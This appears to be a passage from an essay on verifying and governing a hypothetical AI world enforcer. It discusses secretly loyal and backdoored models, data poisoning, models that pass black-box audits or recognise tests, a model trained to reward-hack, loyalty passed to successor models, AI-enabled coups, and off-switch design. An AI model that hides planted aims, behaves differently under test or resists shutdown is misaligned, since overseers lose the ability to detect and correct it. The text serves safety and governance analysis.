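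No one planned the 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their scope, but someone who plants a loyalty does so deliberately and has every reason to make it hard to find. Company safety reports do not always cover this danger. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), for example, leaves out threats in which people intend the harm.

### The specification and the training record

Governments could easily confirm that they had all signed the same specification, but it would be harder to confirm what the system learned from it. Developers turn a specification into thousands of practice cases and grades, which settle questions that the text leaves open. Suppose the specification forbids preparations for aggression, and the trainers write 1,000 borderline cases about troop movements. If they count Chinese movements as preparations in 60 per cent of the cases and similar American ones in 30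 per cent, the system will learn a bias against China even though the specification is impartial. Inspectors could look for this bias by swapping the countries' names in each case and comparing the verdicts. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic bias the easiest kind of tampering to detect.

For the training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording where every item came from, storing the data in a form nobody can alter, and regularly comparing copies kept in different places. These measures would show that the data had not changed since the governments approved them, but not that they were harmless to begin with. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden response in models with up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Banerjee and Aarne assume that a much larger model might train on 100 trillion word fragments, which would fill about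 87 billion documents of the same length. If 250 were still enough at that scale, which nobody has shown, an inspector reading documents at random would need to read about a billion to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a malicious one.

Inspectors could also repeat parts of the training, as they might to enforce limits on AI development. Spot checks would probably expose widespread falsification. But if the builder had falsified only one of 100,000 intervals, repeating 300 of them would have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it, so the inspectors would have to repeat nearly the whole run. Governments might accept that much work for a system that was going to replace their armies. However, Banerjee and Aarne point out that training does not currently give exactly the same result twice, and that recording every step would take an enormous amount of storage. Even a perfect repetition would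 prove only that the declared data produced the declared model.

### Looking for a planted aim

Inspectors can also examine the finished model. Researchers have tested this by planting hidden aims in models and then trying to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave such a model to four teams that did not know its objective. The three teams that could study the model's internal numbers and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Lamerton and Roger (2026) write in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that tools that analyse a model's internal activity could recover the objective, but direct questioning never did so under realistic conditions.

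Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to one politician in three open models, the largest about 20 times the size of the smallest. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to bring it out, and in at most 1 per cent of similar conversations about other politicians.

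The two researchers then measured what auditors could find only by talking to the models. Auditors found nothing with any of five methods when they knew only that a secret loyalty was possible, or when they also knew which situations triggered it. When they knew who the politician was, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. An automated auditing program could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones until the researchers gave it both the politician's identity and the triggering situation. Even then, the smallest ordinary model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its audits.

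Even at a detection rate of 10 per cent, an auditor who makes 30 independent attempts has a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. A government checking an AI enforcer would also have a short list of suspects, beginning with whoever built it. But Lamerton and Roger knew what they had planted, so they could discard false alarms by hand, which a real inspector could not do. When they diluted the planted data with ordinary conversations, the rate fell to about 3 per cent or less. A thorough inspector would also have to try many situations. Testing 50 possible principals in 1,000 situations, with 20 audits of each combination, would take a million audits.

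Checking the data worked better. The researchers had another AI model read 100 conversations from each training set and rate how worrying they were. When one eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted. When the share was about 3 per cent, one of the three was. These numbers are tiny, but finding a single planted conversation could be enough to start an investigation. Instilling the loyalty also took a training file of about 60,000 conversations, whereas instilling a fixed response to a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 examples, so inspectors may have more to find than the figure of 250 documents suggests. But *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which models picked up traits from data that looked innocent, so reading the data would not be enough by itself.

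In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic deliberately trained a more capable model, Hacker-Opus, to get high scores by cheating. In simulations of recent real incidents, it took part in every unauthorised attack, and the version without this training never did. Yet one of the researchers wrote that it was very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that anything was wrong. Hacker-Opus had no loyalty to any person or state, so it is only indirect evidence about an enforcer. But the simulated attacks revealed what the normal tests missed, which suggests that inspectors should recreate the exact situation they fear. For an enforcer, that would be a confrontation between its builder and another great power.

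### Models that recognise a test

Such a simulation helps only if the model behaves in it as it would in a real crisis. Anthropic warns that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. In one audit, its researchers found signs that the model had recognised the test in some runs, and they could not rule out subtler recognition in the others. Human soldiers also behave better during inspections, but they cannot keep up the pretence for years without someone noticing.

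Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), of the UK government institute AISI, tried to make tests more realistic in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed three Anthropic models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants, looked for attempts to sabotage safety research, and reported none. When the researchers ran real work through the simulation, the models could not reliably tell it from the original, but they recognised the safety scenarios as tests to some extent. The absence of sabotage is therefore only moderately reassuring.

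Regulators have had this problem with cars. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. There would be few chances to check an enforcer in real conditions, because a narrow loyalty might affect its decisions only in a great-power crisis, which might happen once in a generation.

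Examining the model's internal activity could avoid some of these difficulties because it relies less on what the model says. Banerjee and Aarne report that such methods can often detect planted behaviour that is missed in conversation. Inspectors would look for signs that the model gives one country special weight in its decisions, but it may be difficult to distinguish loyalty from the ordinary knowledge about the United States and China that every capable model contains. They would also need the model file itself, and a Chinese inspector with full access to an American enforcer might be able to copy the most capable AI system in the world. The builder would therefore prefer to offer only conversation, the kind of access that worked worst in the experiments.

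An imperfect audit can make a bargain possible. In the earlier example of two states dividing 100 units, a deal was possible only if each state's suspicion of the enforcer was at most 20 per cent. Suppose a government's suspicion starts at 30 per cent, and the audit never flags an honest system. A clean result would lower that suspicion to 20 per cent or less if the audit catches at least 42 per cent of disloyal systems. If the government started at 50 per cent, the audit would have to catch at least 75 per cent. Nobody can give a reliable detection rate for a frontier model, because researchers have measured detection only on aims they planted themselves, and an intelligence service might hide one better.

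### The copy on duty

It should be easier to confirm that the enforcer in use is the one the inspectors tested. A short calculation turns a model's file into a fingerprint called a hash, which changes if even one number in the file changes. Banerjee and Aarne propose checking running models against the hash of the approved version, preferably through a channel built into the hardware. Several parties would have to authorise any replacement. The check must also cover the standing instructions that operators give the model, since someone could change those without changing the file.

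This would be a strong safeguard if the chips report the correct hash. Inspectors would have to track the chips from the factory to the data centre, so they would again be doing some of the old work of guarding physical equipment. Governments have much more experience with that than with judging a model's aims.

### Loyalty that passes to the next generation

Neyman wants his night watchman to keep improving itself, so the hash would stop matching after the first upgrade, and inspectors would have to check each new version. If they had a 95 per cent chance of judging each upgrade correctly, they would have a 60 per cent chance of judging ten in a row correctly, and a 36 per cent chance of judging twenty.

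Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a secret loyalty could survive such upgrades. The head of an AI project first replaces employees with AI systems that openly obey him. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation helps design its successors and makes them loyal too. Eventually an army buys the loyal systems, which wait for his order. Today, planting a loyalty in a prominent model would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice, but once AI systems do that work there may be no colleagues to notice it.

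Military buyers would test the systems, but Davidson and his colleagues think the outcome may be decided long before then, because an earlier generation of AI could already have prepared its successors to pass the tests. The buyers may also have weaker AI systems than the seller, or too little access to the model and its training data. The scenario assumes AI far more capable than today's, and they acknowledge that detection will improve too. Nobody has demonstrated the whole chain of events.

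Some of its conditions are already appearing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. People therefore read roughly one in a million of all the records, or fewer. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about faults that nobody planted, which could pass from one generation to the next in the same way. They also report that people still make the important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

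But human approval may be a weak safeguard. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI assistant had secret instructions to favour. An inspector who relied on AI to read a trillion-word training record could be swayed in the same way.

Inspectors under a treaty would therefore need to examine more than the enforcer itself. They would need to know which AI systems wrote its code, produced its training data and graded its answers, and whether anyone had tampered with those systems. American and Chinese companies are already building the likely predecessors of any enforcer, and neither country has inspectors at the other's companies.

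The builder might not know about a secret loyalty either. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have secret access to the leading AI companies through insiders by the time AI automates the companies' research. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also lists employees and misaligned AI systems among those who might plant a secret loyalty. A builder with its own doubts would have less to offer a suspicious rival, because it too would want compensation for the risk.

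### Building it together

The most direct remedy would be for rival powers to build the enforcer together. American and Chinese engineers would work jointly on the data, the code and the training, and nothing would go ahead unless both sides signed off. This would restore one advantage of a human force, because a plot would again have to get past people who could go home and talk about it.

AI companies have tried something similar on a small scale. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 for behaviour such as self-preservation and helping users do harm. The exercise shows that competitors will sometimes let each other test their models. But these models were already available to the public, so neither company had to reveal its most valuable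 secrets.

A joint enforcer would require far more disclosure. Every engineer on the project would learn how to build the most capable AI system in the world, and could take that knowledge home. The country ahead in AI would give up much of its lead on the day the project began, before it received any protection in return.

The engineers would also have to decide whose AI tools to use. If American systems wrote most of the code, the Chinese engineers would probably check it with Chinese systems, and the Americans would want to check those systems. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends monitors from independent sources because someone with access to the training process could compromise the monitor as well as the model. In one experiment it cites, 32 planted examples were enough to compromise a safety filter.

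Even a perfect joint project would reassure only the countries that took part. India or Brazil might suspect that an enforcer built by the United States and China served those two countries. Adding engineers from more countries would help, but each new participant would also give another intelligence service access to the project.

### Publishing the design

Peterson and colleagues favour a design that anyone can examine. Many separate watchers would monitor the world and one another, and take immediate physical action against any watcher that malfunctioned. All the powers would switch the system on at the same moment. The proposal's main attraction is that it requires very little trust in any single institution.

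Openness is less useful for a trained model than for conventional software with strong security. Publishing the specification, the monitoring software and the chip designs would let thousands of outsiders look for faults. Publishing the model itself would let them use the most effective methods for examining its internals, but it would also give every government and criminal group a copy on which to practise attacks for as long as they liked. Neyman's night watchman could not stay ahead of its rivals if everyone had it.

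Peterson and colleagues also warn that, under the plan for simultaneous release, one power may be able to build the system before the others once the design is public, and use its lead for a first strike. Even a government with no wish to attack might do so for fear that another would. They see "no simple answer" to this.

### Two systems that watch each other

Neyman's alternative of paired American and Chinese night watchmen would make verification much easier. China could assume that the American system favoured the United States and rely on its own to resist, so it would not need proof that the American system was impartial. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar precaution inside government, where officials could have models from several companies check one another's work, because if someone has tampered with one model, the others may still be sound.

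The precaution works for checking documents because nobody is hurt when two models disagree. But two enforcers could disagree about whether a fleet leaving port was on exercise or on its way to invade. Each would have to be strong enough to stop the other's side, so neither would have a monopoly of force. If one improved faster, the other's government would have to catch up or accept that its protection was failing. Both governments would then be racing to build better AI, as they were before the agreement.

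Mistakes would also matter more. If each system had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other had begun an attack, the chance of at least one such error over 20 years would be about 33 per cent. A human commander can telephone the other side and wait. The systems could be programmed to wait as well, but a government that feared a surprise attack would want the delay to be short.

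The pair would therefore restore most of the rivalry that the enforcer was meant to end. Having two systems might still be better than the present situation, since they could share sensor data, warn each other about planned exercises and act together against a smaller country or a terrorist group. The Cold War powers did some of this without AI. But neither system could disarm its own builder against that builder's will, and a security-only authority has to be able to disarm everyone.

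A single enforcer with monitors from both countries would come closer to such an authority. If each monitor could only raise an alarm, it would have no weapons to use in a quarrel. The governments would then have to decide how to respond to an alarm and whether either could stop the enforcer alone, a power that would bring back the veto. They would also have to trust the enforcer enough to give up their own forces. At the founding, inspectors would therefore have to look for hidden aims in the enforcer, which are much harder to find than the hidden warheads that were the old problem of verification.

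## Fear of a world tyranny

Even if inspectors convinced every government that the AI enforcer had no hidden aims, they could still fear what it might do openly once nobody was strong enough to oppose it. This fear is far older than AI, and some of the people who expressed it most forcefully also wanted to end war.

### Kant's objection

Immanuel Kant hoped that states would one day settle their quarrels by law, but he did not want a single power to absorb them all. He warned that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and end in the "graveyard of freedom" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He also thought laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so the despotism would eventually lapse into anarchy. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he preferred a peace that rests on a balance between vigorous competitors.

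Rival states protect people from one another's governments, even in peacetime. Germans who opposed Hitler found refuge in Britain and the United States, and foreign armies eventually destroyed his government. In 1979 Vietnamese troops drove Pol Pot from power in Cambodia, and Tanzanian troops did the same to Idi Amin in Uganda. A world tyranny would leave people no border to flee across and no foreign army to rescue them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz feared that a world government might become such a tyranny, and that resistance to it might cause endless civil wars.

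The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that Kant kept a world federation with coercive powers as his ideal and wanted a voluntary league as a step towards it. In the 1780s he thought that states could compel one another to unite, just as individuals living without law may compel one another to form a state, but he later came to object to forcing states to join. He thought that individuals without a state gain something even from a bad one. But the citizens of existing states may already have courts and elections, which a union on the strongest state's terms could destroy.

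On Kleingeld's reading, Kant opposed forcing a state into a union mainly because it overrides the people's right to govern themselves, and less because of the risk of tyranny. It overrides that right even if the union would treat them better than their present rulers do. People who want to get rid of a dictator may not want to join that particular union.

Kant's objection therefore applies to a leading state that switches on an enforcer without other states' consent, however good its intentions. The objection is much weaker against an enforcer that states have accepted by treaty. The encyclopedia also describes a related worry, from Michael Walzer, that a world government would erase distinct cultures. A fair answer is that an authority limited to security would leave schools, languages and religion to the states.

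Kant's belief that a world despotism would eventually fall apart is less reassuring if the despot has AI. An emperor's orders once took weeks to reach distant provinces, and governors could quietly ignore them. An AI enforcer could apply the same rule everywhere within seconds, so distance would no longer weaken the despot's laws.

### The commander and the committee

The planners of the early 1960s more specifically feared the commander of the world force, who would lead the only army on earth once every state had disarmed. Louis Sohn called this danger "Caesar worship", after the Roman general whose soldiers followed him into a civil war against their own government. To prevent it, Sohn proposed a committee of five or seven commanders, preferably all from small nations.

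A committee could offer a lot of protection if its members decided independently. Suppose each officer has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to seize power. The risk from a single commander is then 10 per cent, but the chance that at least three of a committee's five members are willing is under 1 per cent.

Marshall doubted the committee's competence and impartiality. In *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force*, he also questioned what Sohn's distinction between the two blocs and other countries would mean after complete disarmament, and whether small nations could provide people experienced enough to run such a complicated force. He added that Sohn had not shown that shared command would prevent a takeover.

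Marshall's point about the blocs is weak, because countries can remain political allies after they disarm. His doubt that a committee prevents a takeover is much stronger. In 1973 the heads of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police seized power together, and the army commander, Augusto Pinochet, soon dominated the other three. Argentina's three service chiefs carried out a coup in 1976. Committee members talk to one another, share grievances and can promise one another part of the spoils, so their decisions are not independent.

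An AI enforcer would not need a general with devoted troops, which removes this danger. But someone would still have authority to give it orders or interpret its specification, so Sohn's question of how to divide that authority would remain.

### Why rulers need other people

Sohn's committee would have needed soldiers to rule the world, which would have been a second safeguard against tyranny. In their Forethought report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people may refuse. Advanced AI could replace all of them. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their effect, and a ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who had helped him into power.

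Soldiers have not been a very reliable safeguard. Davidson and his colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army stood aside. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that most soldiers want to avoid fighting their own side, so they join whoever they think will win. A plotter can summon the senior officers and announce that they have all agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support it. Plotters seize radio stations to create the same impression.

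Even after a successful coup, rulers need cooperation. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. A government with AI systems to replace discontented officials and workers would have had less reason to give up power.

### Twenty units and one order

Needing many people to carry out an order can protect against tyranny. Suppose an unlawful order, such as one to imprison every opposition leader in the world, needs 20 military units, and each unit has an 80 per cent chance of complying. If the units decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1.2 per cent. If they are all copies of one AI model and decide alike, the chance is 80 per cent.

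The copies could also be much safer than people. If the builders train the model to refuse unlawful orders and it complies only 0.1 per cent of the time, such an order almost never succeeds. But the training has to be very good. A model that complies 5 per cent of the time refuses much more often than any of the human units, yet it is about four times as dangerous as all 20 of them together.

| Who receives the unlawful order | Chance that each complies | Chance that the order succeeds |
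|---|---|---|
| 20 independent human units | 80 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| 20 copies that decide alike | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 20 copies trained to refuse | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 20 copies trained to refuse more reliably | 0.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Two independent models that must both agree | 5 per cent | 0.25 per cent |

The example assumes that every unit is essential, that nobody can replace a unit that refuses, and that the human units do not influence one another. Singh's account of coups suggests the last assumption is often false. The first may be false too, since Davidson thinks 10 per cent of a military could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing. If any two of the 20 units are sufficient, and each has only a 10 per cent chance of joining, a plotter has a 61 per cent chance of finding at least two. The 1.2 per cent figure is therefore a very favourable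 estimate of the human safeguard, which works best when a tyrant needs nearly everyone.

A plotter may also be able to ask an AI model for help repeatedly. If each differently worded order has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the model's training, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. A plotter who approached 100 colonels would probably be arrested long before reaching the last one. Davidson and his colleagues want AI systems to alert several independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup, which would make repeated attempts riskier.

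They also want armed forces to use AI from several suppliers. Davidson's example on AXRP is a military robot that one company's system controls and another company's system can shut down. An unlawful order then has to get past both systems, as in the last row of the table. The benefit is smaller if both systems have the same faults, but using several suppliers is probably the best available substitute for soldiers who think for themselves.

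Splitting control is harder for a world enforcer than for a national army. One suggestion in the Forethought report is that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that any repression at home would need human soldiers. Because a world authority has no foreigners, the same rule would prevent its autonomous weapons from firing on anyone. That might suit Neyman's hope of destroying weapons without injuring people, but it would leave human soldiers to do any task that required firing on people.

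### Rule by the people in control

An AI enforcer could lead to tyranny in three ways. The people who control it could use it against everyone else, the system itself could become the ruler, or a rule set at the founding could continue to bind people who no longer want it. The proposals of Goertzel and Neyman, or discussion of them, include five safeguards: a narrow specification, a machine without personal ambition, limited surveillance, a duty to prevent lock-in, and a planned retirement. Each safeguard works better against some of these dangers than against others.

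A narrow specification is the most useful of the five against ambitious controllers. An enforcer that has learned to act only against invasions and mass destruction should refuse to arrest a journalist. But somebody has to decide what the specification means. Suppose the specification allows the enforcer to stop attacks on its data centres, and workers strike at a power station that supplies one. If an official panel rules that the strike is an attack, an enforcer that always follows the panel will break the strike.

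The Forethought report considers how AI systems should interpret the text they enforce and finds problems with every method. If a system follows what the drafters intended, they gain enormous power, because they may have had intentions that no reader could guess. If it predicts and obeys a committee's rulings, the committee can stage a coup. A human army would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed to be the legislature and the government as well, but a perfectly deferential AI army would obey. If the system interprets the text for itself, it may act on a loophole that nobody noticed.

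One possible remedy is to have the system predict what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith. Davidson argues that AI systems, like people, can work with ideas as loose as good faith. That seems right for flagrant abuses, but in a close case the system would have to decide whether the committee was honest, and the final judgement would pass from the committee to the system. The report's firmest advice is to search in advance, on a huge scale, for strange and controversial cases and test both the text and the system on them.

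An AI enforcer's lack of ambition would not protect against a world tyranny. Ambitious generals have overthrown many dictators, so an enforcer with no aims of its own would serve a dictator more dependably than any general.

Limiting surveillance helps if the limit is on what the enforcer records. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggested AI inspectors that search for self-replicating weapons, report only on those, and then have their memories erased, which is impossible with human inspectors. Another commenter replied that people would have little reason to trust a promise to do this, and that governments would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes once they had become normal. New controllers cannot recover information that nobody kept, but they can change what the system reports and records from one day to the next.

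An enforcer also needs a minimum level of surveillance to detect surprise attacks and attempts to overthrow it. A tyrant could use the same information to find the organisers of a resistance movement.

Neyman would give the night watchman a duty to prevent lock-in, and he counts entrenched, AI-enforced authoritarianism as one form of it. If the duty worked, the enforcer would oppose its own controllers when they tried to make their power permanent. The duty is likely to cause trouble at the founding, because one-party states would ask whether it was aimed at them. If they won an exemption, other governments would want one too.

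Without such a duty, a narrow enforcer would protect national dictators, since its main task would be to stop invasions. It would have turned back the Tanzanian army in 1979. Neyman's night watchman is supposed to prevent genocide, so it might itself have acted against Pol Pot. But one commenter asked who could intervene against a government that was brutal but not genocidal. A dictator whose army was made up of loyal machines would have little to fear from it, and the enforcer would protect him from foreign armies.

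A plan to retire the enforcer works only if its controllers allow it. People who have used the enforcer to take power would presumably cancel the plan.

### Rule by the enforcer itself

A lack of personal ambition matters more when the feared ruler is the machine itself. Goertzel argues that power corrupts humans, not minds in general, which gives some reason to think that an AI enforcer would not want riches, flattery or revenge. But it might still seize power while doing its job. Neyman would have the night watchman block rival superintelligences, resist unauthorised attempts to change it, improve itself and perhaps earn its own money. Each of these duties has a sensible purpose, but a system that wanted to rule the world would do the same things, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the enforcer was protecting the peace or itself.

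A narrow specification restrains the enforcer only if training instils it accurately and instils no other values. One commenter doubted that this was possible because of emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. The commenter inferred that an aligned night watchman would also pick up many values beyond keeping the peace, so governments could not rely on it to be politically neutral. This inference goes beyond the experimental evidence, but the concern is reasonable, because a model that can judge what counts as aggression has to know a great deal about politics.

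The enforcer would also decide how much surveillance its duties required. A limit in its specification would help as long as the enforcer respected it. A separate monitor could check whether it did, but the monitor would need access to the enforcer's data and some way to stop it from exceeding the limit.

In *AI will create a World Government* (2025), Ira Straus expects an artificial general intelligence to set up a world government on its own initiative, to secure global stability and its own position. Straus is sympathetic to the old federalist movement and sees an opportunity as well as a danger. In the tradition he describes, from Hobbes to Hamilton, a government becomes less violent when it can act against individual offenders, because a weak central power has to make war on a whole province to punish a few people in it. AI could carry this much further by finding one dangerous person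 or experiment among billions, so that everyone else could be left alone.

The same ability would let a government interfere with anybody it chose. Straus concludes that the result will be a totalitarian nightmare worse than any before, a libertarian paradise with wide local autonomy, "or both". Both could be true of a town that set its own taxes, ran its own schools and followed its own customs while the enforcer read every message in it for signs of a biological weapon. The residents would have more local freedom than most people have today, but only as long as the enforcer allowed it. An old republican argument holds that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, and by that standard the town would not be free.

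Straus does not expect instructions to bind such a system permanently, because it would reprogram itself. He would rather build lasting channels through which people could argue with it. They might persuade it, for example, that it needs many independent voices to correct its mistakes. Persuasion may be the only hope if the system is already beyond control, but it is a very weak way to limit an authority, because the limits would hold only if the system found the arguments convincing.

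An enforcer with a duty to prevent lock-in could take that duty as a reason to hand power back to people. It could also suppress a political movement now because it concluded that the movement might one day lead to permanent dictatorship. A duty this open-ended gives the machine a reason to interfere in ordinary politics, which the narrow specification was meant to prevent.

Retirement would be the cleanest protection against tyranny if the system accepted it. But Goertzel's Nanny would retire in favour of a more intelligent AI, so a machine would still rule.

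### A rule that nobody can change

The enforcer could do exactly what its founders wanted and still become oppressive. Suppose the founders forbid any use of force to change a border. Most people would support that rule at first. A century later, almost everyone in a region might want independence but have no lawful way to leave. If the region's militia fought for independence, an enforcer that classed the militia as an aggressor would disarm it every time.

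Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this problem with Davidson. The United States exists because some British colonies broke the law, and Filan thought it could be healthy for parts of a state to break away illegally now and then. Davidson had believed that AI systems could follow the law and still leave enough room for change, but he conceded that even a careful version of this might lock in too much. If California declared independence with wide public support but no legal right, an automated army would have to either intervene or stand aside. Nobody knows in advance which human soldiers would do, but the designers of an AI army would determine its response when they trained it, even if they didn't intend to.

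Davidson suggested telling AI systems to weigh all the interests and decide wisely in a constitutional crisis. This would make the rule less rigid, but giving the machine more discretion would increase the danger of rule by the enforcer. A precise specification reduces that danger but is more likely to become outdated. The founders cannot fully avoid both problems, but they could reduce them by stating precisely what the enforcer must never do and making the rest of the text easy to amend.

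Narrowness is still an advantage, because a short list of duties can go wrong in fewer ways than a complete code of laws. Neyman relies on this when he says a system that only keeps the peace would not lock in much. He also warns that some specifications would lock in a lot, and borrows the example of an important old treaty that gave the Vatican great power and was still in force. One commenter thought he had not avoided the problem at all, and that giving all power to a single superintelligence should count as lock-in from the start.

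A duty to prevent lock-in could oblige the enforcer to allow changes to its own rules, but it does not specify which changes are legitimate. If the enforcer follows the official amendment procedure, the great powers that control the procedure can block every reform. If it sometimes overrides the procedure for the sake of later generations, it is making the law itself. Limits on surveillance help less, though they let reformers meet and organise without fear. The enforcer's lack of ambition makes no difference, because an old rule can stay in force even if nobody wants power.

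Planned retirement is the best answer to an outdated rule, because it works even if nobody can agree on an amendment. Goertzel's limit of 200 years would mean waiting about seven or eight generations. A shorter term would be dangerous in a different way, because states that had lived without armies for 30 years would know when the enforcer would stop, and each would want to be ready to rearm before its neighbours. It would be safer to retire the enforcer gradually, with states rebuilding small defensive forces while it was still monitoring them.

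One commenter on Neyman's post would rather have several night watchmen with separate territories and let people move freely between them. People would again have somewhere to flee, as they do among Kant's rival states, and a region with a bad rule would lose its inhabitants. The commenter thought war between the regions was unlikely because each would have a night watchman. But regional night watchmen, like a paired American and Chinese system, would leave the world without a monopoly of force.

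### The off-switch

All three dangers would be less serious if people could turn the enforcer off. But an enforcer that is easy to switch off is also easy to capture or disable. Even a blackmailer with no army could threaten to switch it off unless its operators gave in. Making it harder to switch off would also make it harder to correct.

Dividing the switch between several people seems to solve the problem. Suppose seven officials each hold a key. If the enforcer develops a serious fault, each has a 70 per cent chance of recognising it and turning the key in time. A plotter who wants to disable the enforcer has a 10 per cent chance of stealing or buying each key. If all these events are independent, the results depend on how many keys a shutdown requires:

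| Keys required | Chance of stopping a faulty enforcer | Chance that a plotter can disable it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 3 | 97 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| 4 | 87 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| 7 | 8 per cent | 1 in 10 million |

Three or four keys look like a good compromise, but a much worse one when the officials represent governments, because governments have allies. Suppose three of the seven officials belong to one alliance. If a shutdown takes three keys, they can switch the enforcer off when their alliance attacks. If it takes four, they cannot do that, but they can withhold their keys when a fault works in the alliance's favour. The other four officials would then all have to turn theirs, and the chance of that is only 24 per cent.

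The founders also have to decide what the enforcer should do when someone tries to shut it down. Neyman wants it to resist unless people follow the agreed procedure. The enforcer then has to judge whether they have followed it, and a faulty enforcer may judge wrongly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar prefer autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI system's judgement. That would be safer if the enforcer were faulty, but the switch would be ordinary equipment, and anyone who captured enough of it could leave the world undefended.

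A partial shutdown would make mistakes in either direction less harmful. The founders could let a few officials suspend the enforcer's weapons for a week while its sensors kept working, and require many more to agree before retiring it permanently. An aggressor could still use that week to attack, so states would want to keep enough forces to hold out until the enforcer returned. The more forces they kept, the less complete the enforcer's monopoly would be, and the less damage a world tyrant could do with the enforcer.

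In 1946 the fear of a world tyranny was mostly a Soviet fear of American control. An AI enforcer would give every government a stronger reason to share that fear, because it could keep a tyrant in power without the soldiers and officials that earlier tyrants needed. This would make the system harder to establish and more dangerous once it was running. Governments would also have to choose the number of keys before they had seen the system handle a crisis, and if they set the number too high, they might not be able to lower it later.
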